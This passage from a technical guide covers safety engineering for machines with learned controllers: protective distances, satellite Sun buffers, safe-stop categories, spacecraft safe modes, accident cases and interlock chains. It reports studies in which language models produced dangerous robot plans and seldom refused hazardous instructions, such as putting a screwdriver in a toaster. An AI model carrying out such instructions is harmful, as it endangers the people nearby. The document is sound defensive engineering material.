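Designers can cover some of these cases with a second measure. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), usually known as ISO 13855, addresses where to place light curtains, scanners, gates and similar safeguards. It requires additional measures against an unexpected restart if a person can be completely inside the protected space. On machine A, that could be a restart button that cannot be reached from inside the enclosure and is placed where the technician can see the whole enclosure.

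The same hazard can also have more than one suitable quantity to limit. ISO 10218-2 now contains the rules for robots that share a workspace with people, previously in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. IBF Solutions lists the types of collaboration they cover. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot must keep its distance from people. In power and force limiting, it may touch them, but not hard enough to injure them. In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm. Machine B's designers could therefore set a minimum distance from people, a maximum force, or both.

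### The distance for a robot arm

Suppose machine B's arm is moving at 1.5 metres per second towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The safety device takes 0.1 seconds to detect the person and apply the brakes, and the arm then slows evenly to a standstill in 0.4 seconds. The protective distance is the gap at which the person has to trigger the device if the arm is to stop before the two meet. It has four parts:

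- The person walks for the full 0.5 seconds: 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 metres.
- The arm moves at full speed until the brakes act: 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 metres.
- The arm's average speed while braking is half its starting speed: 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 metres.
- Allowances cover measurement errors and how far a hand can get before the sensor detects it: 0.20 metres.

The total is 1.45 metres, and more than half of it comes from the person's movement. Halving the braking time would reduce the distance to 0.98 metres, and about two thirds of that saving would come from giving the person less time to walk.

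ISO 13855 gives the same result. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a maker of safety equipment, sets out the formula for a moving hazard when the direction of the person's approach is unknown:

S = (K × T) + DDS + SM + Z

K is the person's speed and T is the total time until the machine has stopped, so K × T is the distance the person covers in that time, 0.80 metres. SM is the distance the hazard moves, 0.45 metres. DDS is the distance a part of the body can reach past the safeguard before triggering it, and Z allows for measurement uncertainty, weakening brakes and similar factors. DDS and Z together make up the remaining 0.20 metres. Manufacturers who measure the stopping time for T have to use the longest of ten measurements.

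The formula for SM also has a term for a machine that speeds up before its brakes act. This matters a lot for a learned controller, which might command a sudden acceleration at the worst moment. If the arm can accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, it goes from 1.5 to 2 metres per second during the reaction time. It then takes 0.53 seconds to brake, and the required distance rises to about 1.92 metres. So 1.45 metres is enough only if the arm can never exceed 1.5 metres per second, and the safest way to ensure that is to add a fixed speed limit to the distance limit.

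The allowance for reach also depends on the sensor. The 0.20 metres in the example would suit only a sensor that detects the hand. A scanner near the floor detects legs, and an outstretched hand can be most of a metre in front of them. Allowing 0.85 metres for reach increases the distance to 2.10 metres, before any allowance for measurement error.

ISO 13855 applies only to people aged 14 and over, and it does not cover running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 3 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in half a second and would reach machine B's arm before it stopped. A factory where people might run past the bench needs a barrier or a slower arm.

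If a standard for a particular kind of machine differs from ISO 13855, the more specific standard takes precedence, so machine B's manufacturer would take its final values from ISO 10218-2. The same method should still apply. ISO/TS 15066 calculated its distance from the same quantities: the person's movement, the robot's movement before and during braking, and allowances for reach and measurement errors. The Robot Report describes the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 as consolidating that specification.

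At a shared bench, people will often be closer than 1.45 metres, so a limit based on full speed would keep the arm still for much of the day. But the required distance shrinks as the arm slows. At 0.5 metres per second with the same brakes, it is only 0.66 metres. A device can therefore recalculate the distance continuously and allow the arm less speed as a person approaches. Control barrier functions extend this idea to many limits at once. For work at closer range, the designers would have to rely on limiting the force.

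### The angle for a satellite

Machine D's camera must not point too close to the Sun, and the calculation is almost the same. Suppose the craft is turning towards the Sun at 0.5 degrees per second. The safety device needs 2 seconds to respond, during which the craft turns 1.0 degree. The wheels then slow the turn by 0.05 degrees per second every second, so stopping takes 10 seconds. The average rate while stopping is 0.25 degrees per second, which adds 2.5 degrees. The buffer is therefore 3.5 degrees, plus any error in the angle measurement.

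The braking part of the buffer grows with the square of the turn rate, so a craft turning twice as fast would need a buffer of 12 degrees instead of 7. Limiting the turn rate is an easy way to keep the buffer small.

The device has to stop the satellite's rotation relative to the stars. A satellite that holds its camera at a fixed angle to the ground below still rotates once per orbit, or about 4 degrees per minute in a low orbit, so its camera could end up pointing at the Sun after the device had apparently stopped the turn.

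*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar task flown on a real satellite about the size of a large shoebox. A neural network chose the pointing directions and had to keep a sensor on a target but at least 45 degrees from the Sun. When the Sun came too close to the target's direction, the network turned the sensor away, and after about 1,250 seconds the sensor was more than 30 degrees off target. It stayed outside the forbidden zone throughout. With the figures above, a separate device enforcing the same limit would have to start braking at 48.5 degrees from the Sun.

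The flight is good evidence that a network can respect such a limit in the conditions it met, but not evidence about a fixed limit, because Hobbs and colleagues left the results of their separate guardrail for later work. When they compared the flight with their simulations, the craft's orientation usually matched to within 5 degrees, with the largest differences as it settled after big turns. An error of 5 degrees would use up the whole buffer. A simulation of a long test has more time to drift than a twelve-second prediction, but engineers should still measure the delay and braking on the actual craft before relying on 3.5 degrees.

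### The Warsaw landing

A device can enforce its limit exactly as specified and still contribute to an accident. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The pilots expected a crosswind and gusts, so they followed normal technique and approached faster than usual, with the right wing low. By then the wind had shifted to a tailwind, which made the aircraft faster still. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels about nine seconds later.

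An aircraft must not use its ground braking systems in the air. In 1991, a thrust reverser opened in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, killing all 223 people on board. The A320's control logic checked that the aircraft was on the ground before allowing these systems to operate. It released the spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway, only if there was enough weight on both main landing legs or the wheels were turning fast enough. Reverse thrust required weight on both legs.

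At Warsaw, the left leg carried too little weight, and the wheels slid on the water without spinning up, so the logic treated the aircraft as airborne while it was using up the runway. When the spoilers and reversers came on, less than half of the runway was left. The aircraft ran off the end and hit an earth bank, and two of the 70 people on board died. Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, but they also found that the design had limited the use of the brakes.

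As far as is known, the logic did what its designers had specified. The mistake was to treat "weight on both legs or fast wheels" as meaning "on the ground", which is usually right but was wrong for a one-sided landing on a wet runway. Harper's 2000 paper, *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, uses the accident as an example of the limits on how dependable an intelligent system can be. It also explains that more rigorous programming would not remove this kind of mistake, because mathematical methods can prove that a program matches its specification but not that the specification describes the right behaviour.

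Hazard analysis has a better chance of finding such mistakes. STPA's question about actions that come too late applies to "release the spoilers", and a pilot could have told the analysts that crosswind landings often begin on one wheel. For each quantity they choose, designers should look for situations in which the device would miss the hazard and situations in which it would act when there is no hazard. Operators are likely to know of some situations that the designers don't.

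### Hazards with no simple measure

If machine B works in a laboratory, limits on the arm's movement will not stop it from handing a technician hydrochloric acid instead of water, just as they will not stop a machine from pouring water into acid.

Designers can sometimes create a measurable condition by changing the surroundings. Each bottle could have a barcode, and the robot could place bottles in a hatch that opens on the technician's side only if the code matches the order. The hatch's lock is then an ordinary interlock that doesn't depend on the robot's model. Like the A320's logic, however, it relies on a substitute, in this case the label, so it would let through a bottle that someone had refilled with the wrong liquid.

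Software can also check rules about chemicals if it has a reliable record of what each container holds. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates written laboratory rules into such checks. One rule forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. The translated rule lists the two substances, the actions it covers (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to check (the destination must not already contain an incompatible substance) and the response (block the action). Another program then checks each action against the recorded contents of the containers before the robot takes it.

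Yang and colleagues tested the checks on 70 unsafe scenarios. The checks caught 41 when the researchers' best system had translated the rules, and 54 when people had verified the translations. The other 16 involved hazards for which the system had no type of check, such as heat from a reaction. Yang and colleagues also report that unsafe events fell from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent, but this compares a weaker translation model with a better one, so it does not show how much safer the robot is with the checks than without them.

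These results favour having a chemist verify each translated rule before the robot uses it, which is practical for a few hundred rules. The checks could then be hard-coded. Keeping an accurate record of what each container holds is harder. All the tests ran in a simulator, where the contents of every beaker are recorded exactly, but a real laboratory has spills and mislabelled bottles.

Written requirements can also be used to check movements a robot has already made. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SAFE-SMART, which turns the requirements into formulas about how measured quantities change over time and checks recorded robot movements against those formulas. For example, a formula could require the arm to stay slow from when it picks up a blade until it puts it down. Checking only recordings can reveal a violation but cannot prevent one.

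For some hazards, none of this will work. In 2000, Harper advised engineers to replace the AI component if possible, or otherwise to isolate it or interlock it with conventional parts. If none of these was possible, Harper thought they should withdraw from the project. That is still reasonable advice if the possible harm is severe, although a manufacturer can often narrow the task first, for example by not letting the robot handle acids.

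### Asimov's laws

The best-known safety rules for robots come from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first rule, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

A safety device cannot check these laws because no sensor measures harm, which may be psychological or appear years later. Even whether a physical injury counts as harm depends on the purpose of the action. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that refuses to perform life-saving surgery because a surgeon has to cut the patient. A device that measured the force of a blade on skin could not distinguish surgery from an attack.

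The clause about inaction is an even bigger obstacle. An interlock works by preventing actions, so it needs some acceptable condition to fall back on, such as standing still. Under the first law, standing still is a violation if the robot could have pulled someone out of the way of a forklift. To check the law, a device would have to predict the results of everything the robot might do, including nothing. It would need a model of the world at least as good as that of the controller it supervises.

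Engineers can use part of Asimov's first law if they replace it with narrower conditions. For example, a machine can check the condition "The arm must not press on a person with more than a set force", which covers one kind of injury. This condition does not cover rescue, which the controller has to handle.

### Tests of written rules and safety judgement

Learned models let developers give a robot rules in ordinary language. A developer puts the rules at the start of the model's instructions, and the model assesses whether an action would break them. Such rules can cover hazards that are very hard to measure, but they are not hard-coded constraints, even if nobody can edit their text, because applying them depends on a learned model's output.

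Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind created the ASIMOV benchmark to test how well models make such judgements. They generated situations from hospital injury reports, science fiction and altered photographs, and asked people which instructions were undesirable. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human answers 85.1 per cent of the time when given Asimov's three laws as rules, and 83.6 per cent of the time without any rules. The question it answered also differed slightly between the two tests, so the gap is weak evidence that the laws helped. On the injury reports alone, Gemini scored slightly lower with the laws and GPT-4 Turbo scored slightly higher.

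The researchers also told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its written rules. Agreement fell to 65.1 per cent under Asimov's laws and was 80.9 per cent under a very long set of rules that a model had generated from examples. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules, such as "do not exit the fenced area", leave less to the model's own sense of right and wrong. This seems plausible, but a rule that specific often doesn't need a language model, because a device can measure whether the robot is inside the fence.

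The next version of the benchmark, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models follow stated physical limits. Models were given a picture and a limit, such as a maximum weight of 20 kilograms, and asked to point to objects the robot could safely handle. They broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. Further training on 200 examples produced a model that did better than all the others, so the weakness is at least partly fixable. For weight, a force sensor in the wrist would be more reliable than any judgement from a picture, though it works only once the arm has started to lift.

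Jindal and colleagues also showed models videos of developing accidents and asked them for the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in that time, which is most of machine B's protective distance.

Two studies from 2026 tested language models' own safety judgement, without giving them written rules about the dangers. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, had 23 models plan robot tasks, such as putting down a knife with a child nearby. Leaving the knife on the table completes the task but counts as dangerous, while putting it in a drawer is safe. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4 per cent of tasks, but it produced dangerous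 plans for about 28 per cent. GPT-5 did best on safety, but nearly one in five of its workable plans was still dangerous. Among the 18 open models, larger ones were much better at planning but only slightly better at avoiding danger.

Those models are now well behind the best, but newer ones have also done badly on a real robot. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave six models control of a pair of robot arms and issued four unsafe instructions, 20 times each. Four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, usually refused to stab a baby doll. But every model refused at most 5 per cent of the time when told to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster or a lithium power bank in a pot of water. Google DeepMind's much better figures for Gemini 4 Argon come from a different test, which used disguised requests. Leet and colleagues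 did not test that model.

The robot in this experiment also had a fixed limit, enforced by separate software that cut each command back to what the arms could physically do before they moved. Such software can also cap the size of a single movement. Leet and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra's unsafe actions damaged the hardware. But neither limit would stop a robot from putting a screwdriver into a toaster, because it can do that with slow, gentle movements well within its reach. To prevent that, a laboratory would have to unplug the toaster or keep it out of the robot's reach.

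## Choosing what the machine does when a limit is reached

A limit of 1.45 metres or 48.5 degrees determines only when a safety device acts. Designers must also choose what the machine does next. The condition that the device forces on the machine is called its safe state. No single state is safe for every machine, so a device can enforce a well-chosen limit and still cause harm by forcing the wrong state. Most welding robots can safely stand still without power, but a satellite without power loses its heaters and radio and may never recover.

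### Three ways to stop a factory machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories.

| Category | What happens | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A switch cuts the motors' power at once, and friction or mechanical brakes stop the machine | The motor control has failed |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine to a standstill, then a switch cuts their power | Someone presses the emergency stop of a fast arm |
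| 2 | The motors slow the machine and then hold it still under power | Someone steps briefly into the work area |

Category 0 depends on the fewest working parts, so it is the natural last resort. Most robot arms do not collapse when the power goes off, because springs apply the brakes. But a gripper that holds parts with an electromagnet or a vacuum pump may drop them. A part that falls one metre lands at 4.4 metres per second, and if the arm was swinging sideways at 1.5 metres per second, the part lands nearly 0.7 metres away. A gripper held closed by springs, or a separate power supply for the gripper, prevents such drops.

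In a category 1 stop, the motors keep their power while they slow the machine, which makes the stop smoother (Automation World, *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*). This requires the motors and their control to still work, so designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a set period, whether or not the machine has slowed. If machine B's timer runs for 0.5 seconds and the motors fail to brake, the arm travels 0.75 metres at full speed before the power goes off, instead of stopping within 0.30 metres. A device that measures the arm's speed and cuts the power as soon as the arm isn't slowing enough would avoid most of that extra distance. The braking commands should come from conventional motor controllers, since the learned model may be what has gone wrong.

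A category 2 stop keeps the load in the gripper and lets work resume quickly. It is dangerous if the motor control fails during the pause, because the motors are still powered and can move the arm. A separate device therefore has to check that the arm stays still and cut the power if it moves.

For this reason, IEC 60204-1 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand. The button stays down until someone releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. A scanner or a gate switch triggers a protective stop, for which designers can use any of the three categories.

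None of the categories frees someone who is already trapped. If machine B pins a hand against the bench, a category 2 stop holds the arm there with its motors, and the other two hold it with its brakes. Cutting the power also removes the easiest way to move the arm off the hand. ISO 10218-1 requires a way to move a robot in an emergency without drive power, such as a button that opens the brakes. But if the arm is above the person, opening the brakes may let it sink further, so rescuers need to support it first. Designers can also program the arm to back away a few centimetres before the power goes off, provided nobody is likely to be behind it.

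A stop can also interrupt a task at a bad moment. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random points and comparing its behaviour with an approved plan. For machine B, these trials should include withdrawing permission when the gripper has only half closed on a heavy part.

### Robots that fall over

Cutting the power typically makes a stationary arm safe, as Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out, but a humanoid needs its motors to stay balanced and may topple. When a rigid 1.8-metre pole tips over, its top hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, nearly five times the speed of machine B's arm. This is only a rough guide to a humanoid of that height, because its legs fold as it falls.

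The American company Agility Robotics ran into the problem with its humanoid, Digit. An early version had a safety controller that was not mounted on the robot, and Digit fell if communication between the two failed, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the motors now stay powered until Digit can stop without falling. Agility still kept every Digit it deployed behind barriers.

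Its newest model, Digit 5, is supposed to work without them. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the robot moves out of people's way, stops or sits down. Sitting is a sensible safe state because a seated robot has less far to fall and may need no power to stay up. But sitting down takes time. If it took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres before the robot had finished, so the robot would have to start when the person was more than 3.2 metres away.

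Sitting down also requires the motors and balance controller to work, so it can protect someone who walks up to a functioning robot but not someone standing next to one whose battery has just failed. Because of that risk, the factory still needs to keep people out of falling distance. Customers will get early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, so there is no record yet of how well its responses work in ordinary use.

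Once a robot has fallen, cutting its power immediately (a category 0 stop) is usually best. In August 2026, a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing toppled onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs while engineers tried to hold it down. Its remote-control link had reportedly failed, and the operators appeared to struggle to switch it off, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026). A category 0 stop could not have made this robot fall, because it was already down. A balancing robot therefore needs one stop for when it is upright, another for when it is down, and a reliable way to choose between them, such as a tilt sensor.

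In late 2026, the international safety standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that work began after formal approval in May 2025 and that the developers aim to publish the standard around May 2028. In September 2026, a committee was reviewing the draft and 89 member countries had yet to vote on it, according to TecnoAndroid.

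In August, *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) noted that no published safety standard was specific to balancing industrial robots. Manufacturers must use more general rules or standards for other robots, most of which assume a machine that is fixed or stable at rest, according to the engineering association IEEE (2025). Even when finished, the ISO standard will not cover robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, or robots in places open to the public, so it might not have applied to the robot in Beijing.

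China is moving faster. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027 and suggest a maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A speed limit shortens a robot's stopping distance, but a robot can fall even when standing still. Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that on 2 December the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for further, mandatory standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety.

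### How a spacecraft enters safe mode

A spacecraft in safe mode has to keep working, because it needs sunlight, tolerable temperatures and a radio link to survive. NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995) describes the practice at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the Voyager and Cassini missions. The details differ between spacecraft, but the usual sequence has five steps.

The trigger for a response is often a measurement that stays beyond its limit for several samples in a row, so that one bad reading has no effect. NASA calls for two independent detections if a faulty sensor could otherwise set off a severe response. Where possible, the spacecraft tries milder responses first, such as restarting a single unit.

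Next, the craft cancels its stored commands and switches off all equipment it does not need. Suppose machine D has 100 watt-hours in its battery and normally uses 60 watts, but only 20 in safe mode. Without sunlight, the battery would last an hour and 40 minutes in normal operation and five hours in safe mode. Morgan explains in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* that a sudden loss of power could shut down the main computer before it could run safe mode. Separate protection therefore detects the falling voltage and disconnects equipment, which also preserves the contents of critical memories.

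The craft then turns its solar panels to the Sun, often using simple sensors that measure only the Sun's direction. It must also keep sunlight off sensitive instruments and the radiators that cool its equipment.

To restore radio contact, the spacecraft switches to a low-gain antenna, whose wide beam reaches Earth without precise aiming but carries data slowly. If the craft cannot meet all its needs at once, NASA's priorities are to keep the hardware safe, then receive commands, then send data. Putting commands before data makes sense because ground controllers may be able to repair a silent craft that still receives commands, but they can only watch one that sends data without receiving commands.

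Finally, the craft waits for commands from the ground. JPL's craft typically had to be able to wait two weeks, and they were not supposed to resume cancelled routine work on their own. If no command arrives for too long, a separate routine tries to restore the link, for example by switching to a spare receiver. Morgan notes that this routine repeats until a command gets through, whereas other fault responses eventually switch off so that a false alarm cannot keep them running forever.

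### Events that must not stop

A spacecraft arriving at a planet usually has to fire its engine at a particular time to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. If it enters safe mode instead, it may fly past and never get another chance. Cassini fired its engine for about 96 minutes to enter orbit around Saturn in 2004. A radio signal took about 84 minutes to reach Earth, so reporting a fault and receiving a reply would have taken almost three hours.

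During such critical events, NASA reverses the usual priorities and puts completing the event ahead of the craft's safety. Suppose a fault appears during the burn. If continuing would destroy the craft in 30 per cent of cases and stopping would always lose the mission, it is better to continue, even though the fault is real. During routine photography, a 30 per cent risk would be far too high, because stopping might lose only a few days of pictures.

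Fault protection still operates during a critical event, but its task is to keep the event going, for example by switching to a spare unit. If a fault response has to interrupt the critical commands, they resume when it finishes, according to Morgan. Engineers may also disable some responses beforehand so that a false alarm cannot trigger them. This leaves the craft more exposed to real faults, so the responses should be disabled only during the event and turned back on automatically.

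Few factory tasks justify such an exemption. Machine B can pick up a bracket later, so there is no good reason for it to finish a movement after reaching its distance limit.

### Mars Global Surveyor

NASA lost contact with Mars Global Surveyor on 2 November 2006. In a preliminary report the following April, NASA's review board traced the loss to an update sent in June 2006. The update was supposed to correct a mismatch between settings in the craft's two computers, but it went to the wrong memory address and corrupted two unrelated settings. One kept the solar panels from turning too far, and the other aimed the main antenna at Earth in safe mode.

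Nothing serious happened for five months, until a routine command drove a solar panel against its mechanical stop. The software wrongly registered the panel's drive as jammed and started the protective response, which turned the craft so that one of its two batteries was in direct sunlight. The battery overheated. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and reduced the charging, so both batteries ran down. Because the antenna setting was also wrong, the craft could not report its condition.

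The review board found that the protective response did not check whether the craft's new orientation was thermally safe. It also found that the operators had followed their procedures, but these were not good enough to catch the mistakes. One faulty update had both triggered the safe mode and disabled the radio link needed for recovery.

NASA's 1995 practice required that, outside critical events, a protective response triggered by mistake not endanger the spacecraft. Mars Global Surveyor did not meet this requirement, because its panel drive was not jammed and the response that endangered it was therefore a mistake. The practice did not require on-board protection against operator errors, because omitting it simplified the design. That choice is understandable, but a safe mode should at least not depend on a setting that a single bad upload can corrupt unnoticed.

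### Hitomi

The Japanese space agency, JAXA, lost its X-ray telescope Hitomi on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. JAXA's investigation, published that year, reconstructed the failure from the available data and simulations. After a planned turn, the control software calculated that the telescope was rotating at about 21.7 degrees per hour when it was not rotating. Spinning wheels inside the craft acted to cancel this non-existent rotation, which caused the telescope to rotate.

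Other sensors could have exposed the error, but the software rejected the star tracker's measurements because they differed too much from its own estimate, and it did not check that estimate against the Sun sensor. As the craft drifted out of position, the wheels approached their maximum speed. The on-board protection then switched the craft to a safe mode that used thrusters to stop the rotation.

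Four weeks earlier, operators had uploaded new thruster settings, because extending the telescope's boom had changed how the craft's mass was distributed. The settings were wrong, and the team had not checked them properly. When the thrusters fired, they sped up the rotation until the solar panels and other parts broke off. At the end of April, JAXA stopped trying to recover the telescope.

At 21.7 degrees per hour, Hitomi would have needed nearly 17 hours to turn once. Such slow rotation was a serious problem for its power supply but could not have torn the craft apart. The protective response made the craft spin faster, so waiting for ground controllers, at least for a few hours, would have been better.

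On both spacecraft, the faulty settings caused no trouble until they were used. Operators therefore need to check changes to safe-mode settings at least as thoroughly as changes to everyday settings. The two cases don't show that safe modes are usually harmful. New Horizons entered safe mode ten days before its Pluto flyby in July 2015, and its controllers restored normal operation in time.

### Four questions for choosing a safe state

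Designers can compare possible safe states by asking four questions about each:

1. Can the machine stop from any point in its task without hurting anyone or damaging itself?
2. Can it hold the resulting state, and for how long?
3. Who can rescue the machine or anyone it has trapped, and how soon?
4. What does a false alarm cost?

The machine must be able to hold its safe state for longer than a rescue takes, with a margin for nights, weekends and lost contact. If it can't, the designers need a different safe state or a faster rescue. The consequences of a false alarm affect how readily the device should act. They also affect security, because an attacker who can trigger the response can cause them deliberately.

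Different triggers on the same machine may need different responses. A person walking past a robot that is working properly calls for a milder response than a failed motor does. If a mild response does not work, the machine can switch to a stronger one.

### A safe state for machine B

Machine B can stop almost anywhere. When someone comes too close, its safety device should first slow the arm and then, if necessary, bring it to a category 2 stop. The arm keeps hold of its part and can continue once the person has left, as long as the sensors cover every place within reach where someone could stand. With 20 pauses of five seconds each in an eight-hour shift, the bench loses about 0.3 per cent of its working time, compared with 4 per cent if each stop required a one-minute restart.

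For an emergency stop or a detected fault, a category 1 stop is the better choice, with category 0 as the fallback if the arm does not slow as expected. Spring-applied brakes can hold the arm without power for as long as necessary, and a spring-closed gripper can hold the part.

The weak point is freeing someone whose hand is pinned. During the day a colleague can do it within seconds, but someone working alone at night may have to use their other hand. The brake release should therefore be within reach of the bench, and the force limit should be low enough that the arm cannot injure the person while they wait. If the factory cannot arrange this, nobody should work alone beside the robot.

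### A safe state for machine D

In machine D's safe state, the simpler, rule-based controller takes over from the neural network, stops the rotation and points the panels at the Sun. If the camera is mounted at right angles to the direction the panels face, it ends up 90 degrees from the Sun, well outside the 45-degree zone. But it could still sweep across the Sun during the turn, so to protect it, the craft should close a shutter before turning or choose a route that avoids the Sun.

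With 100 watt-hours in the battery and a load of 20 watts, the craft has at most five hours to find the Sun. Once its panels face the Sun, it can stay that way for weeks if they supply enough power to cover the dark part of each orbit. The ground team can't physically reach the craft and may need several radio passes to find the fault, so JPL's two weeks is a reasonable minimum.

A false alarm would usually mean losing a day or two of pictures. Even so, when the craft reaches the 48.5-degree limit, it should first stop the turn and block further movement towards the Sun. It should enter safe mode only if that fails or the network keeps issuing commands that would break the limit.

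Collision avoidance needs a separate rule. If a fault appears while the craft is firing its thrusters to avoid debris, the rule-based controller should finish the burn and then enter safe mode, provided it can still steer. If it cannot steer, it should stop the thrusters, because a burn in the wrong direction could make a collision more likely.

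## Building interlocks into a factory robot

Machine A's most important safety function is to stop the arm when someone opens the gate in the fence, and to keep it stopped until someone restarts it from outside the fence. A switch on the gate connects through two wires and a safety relay to a circuit that disables the motors. Any of these parts can fail, so much of the design work goes into making sure that a failure stops the robot.

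### From the gate switch to the motors

The chain starts with a coded switch. One half sits on the gatepost, and the other, the actuator, sits on the gate. The actuator contains a radio tag, and the switch turns on its outputs only while it can read the tag's code at close range. Many older switches respond to any magnet, or any metal tongue of the right shape, so a worker with a spare can make an open gate register as closed. A switch that accepts only one code makes this much harder.

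The switch has two outputs, or channels, each with its own wire to the control cabinet. Both wires are live when the gate is closed and dead when it is open. A broken wire or failed power supply therefore stops the robot, just as opening the gate does. The dangerous fault is a wire that stays live after the gate opens, for example because a forklift has crushed the cable and pressed the wire against another live one. To find such faults, the switch regularly turns each output off for a fraction of a millisecond, too briefly to stop the robot, and checks that the voltage disappears. If it doesn't, the switch turns off both outputs, and the loss of voltage on the working wire stops the robot.

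The wires end at a safety relay, which lets the robot run only while both channels are live. If only one channel turns off, the relay stops the robot and will not reset until someone has repaired the fault. The relay's own contacts can also weld together, so it has two sets in series, either of which can break the circuit. A mechanical link connects each set to a monitoring contact, which cannot close if the main contact has welded. The relay cannot reset while a monitoring contact is open.

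A factory with many gates and scanners often uses a safety controller, a programmable computer with two processors that do the same calculation and compare results. If the results differ, the controller turns its outputs off. It can also enforce limits that need arithmetic, such as a maximum speed that falls as a person approaches.

The last part of the interlock is a circuit in the motor drive called safe torque off. A drive turns a motor by switching power transistors on and off in a fast, precise sequence. Safe torque off disables the circuits that switch the transistors, so they stay off and the motor produces no torque. If two transistors short-circuit, they may jerk the motor through part of a turn, but they cannot produce the sequence needed to keep it turning.

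Safe torque off does not slow the arm or hold it up, so the robot also needs brakes. In a category 1 stop, the relay triggers safe torque off only after a fixed delay. Safe torque off also leaves dangerous voltages inside the drive, so an electrician needs a separate isolating switch to open it safely.

| Part | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coded switch | One output sticks on | The other channel stops the robot, and the relay blocks a restart |
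| Cable | A wire breaks | The robot stops although the gate is closed |
| Safety relay | One contact welds shut | The other contact stops the robot, and the relay will not reset |
| Safe torque off | One of its two blocking circuits fails | The other circuit removes the torque, and the drive reports a fault |
| Brake | The lining wears out | Nothing in this chain detects it, and a raised arm may sink |

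None of the electrical faults in the table leaves the motors running while the gate is open. Worn brakes need a separate test. For example, the motor can push against the closed brake while a sensor checks that the joint stays still.

### Keeping the robot's controller out of the chain

The robot's ordinary controller also receives a signal when the gate opens, so it can pause its program and later resume at the right weld. But the safety relay doesn't wait for the controller to reply, because otherwise a frozen program could keep the robot from stopping.

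The ordinary controller also changes too often. Technicians edit welding paths, and the maker of machine B may install a new learned model every few months. If the controller were part of the safety function, someone would have to show after every change that opening the gate still stopped the arm. With a separate safety relay, nobody has to reassess the gate interlock when the model's weights change.

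*Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, lists safety controllers that are independent of the machine's control system among typical protective devices. An independent safety controller can share a cabinet with the ordinary controller. Many robots have the two on neighboring circuit boards, which is acceptable if the ordinary controller cannot change the safety controller's settings, falsify its inputs or block its outputs.

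### Performance levels

A safety function can fail safely, by stopping the robot for no reason, or dangerously, such as by letting it keep moving when the gate opens. Safe failures cost money but seldom hurt anyone. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions from a to e by how often they fail dangerously on average.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures | On one machine running non-stop |
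|---|---|---|
| a | 1 to 10 per 100,000 hours | Once in 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 to 10 per million hours | Once in 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 per million hours | Once in 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 to 10 per 10 million hours | Once in 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | Fewer than 1 per 10 million hours | Less than once in 1,140 years |

A carmaker with 5,000 gates at the boundary between levels d and e would have four or five dangerous failures a year. An average of a thousand years between such failures at each gate is therefore not excessive, even for a robot that the factory will scrap after fifteen years.

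Designers choose the level by considering how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. Machine A could kill someone, people enter only now and then, and nobody can reliably dodge a fast arm, so it requires level d. If people were inside the fence for much of the day, it would require level e.

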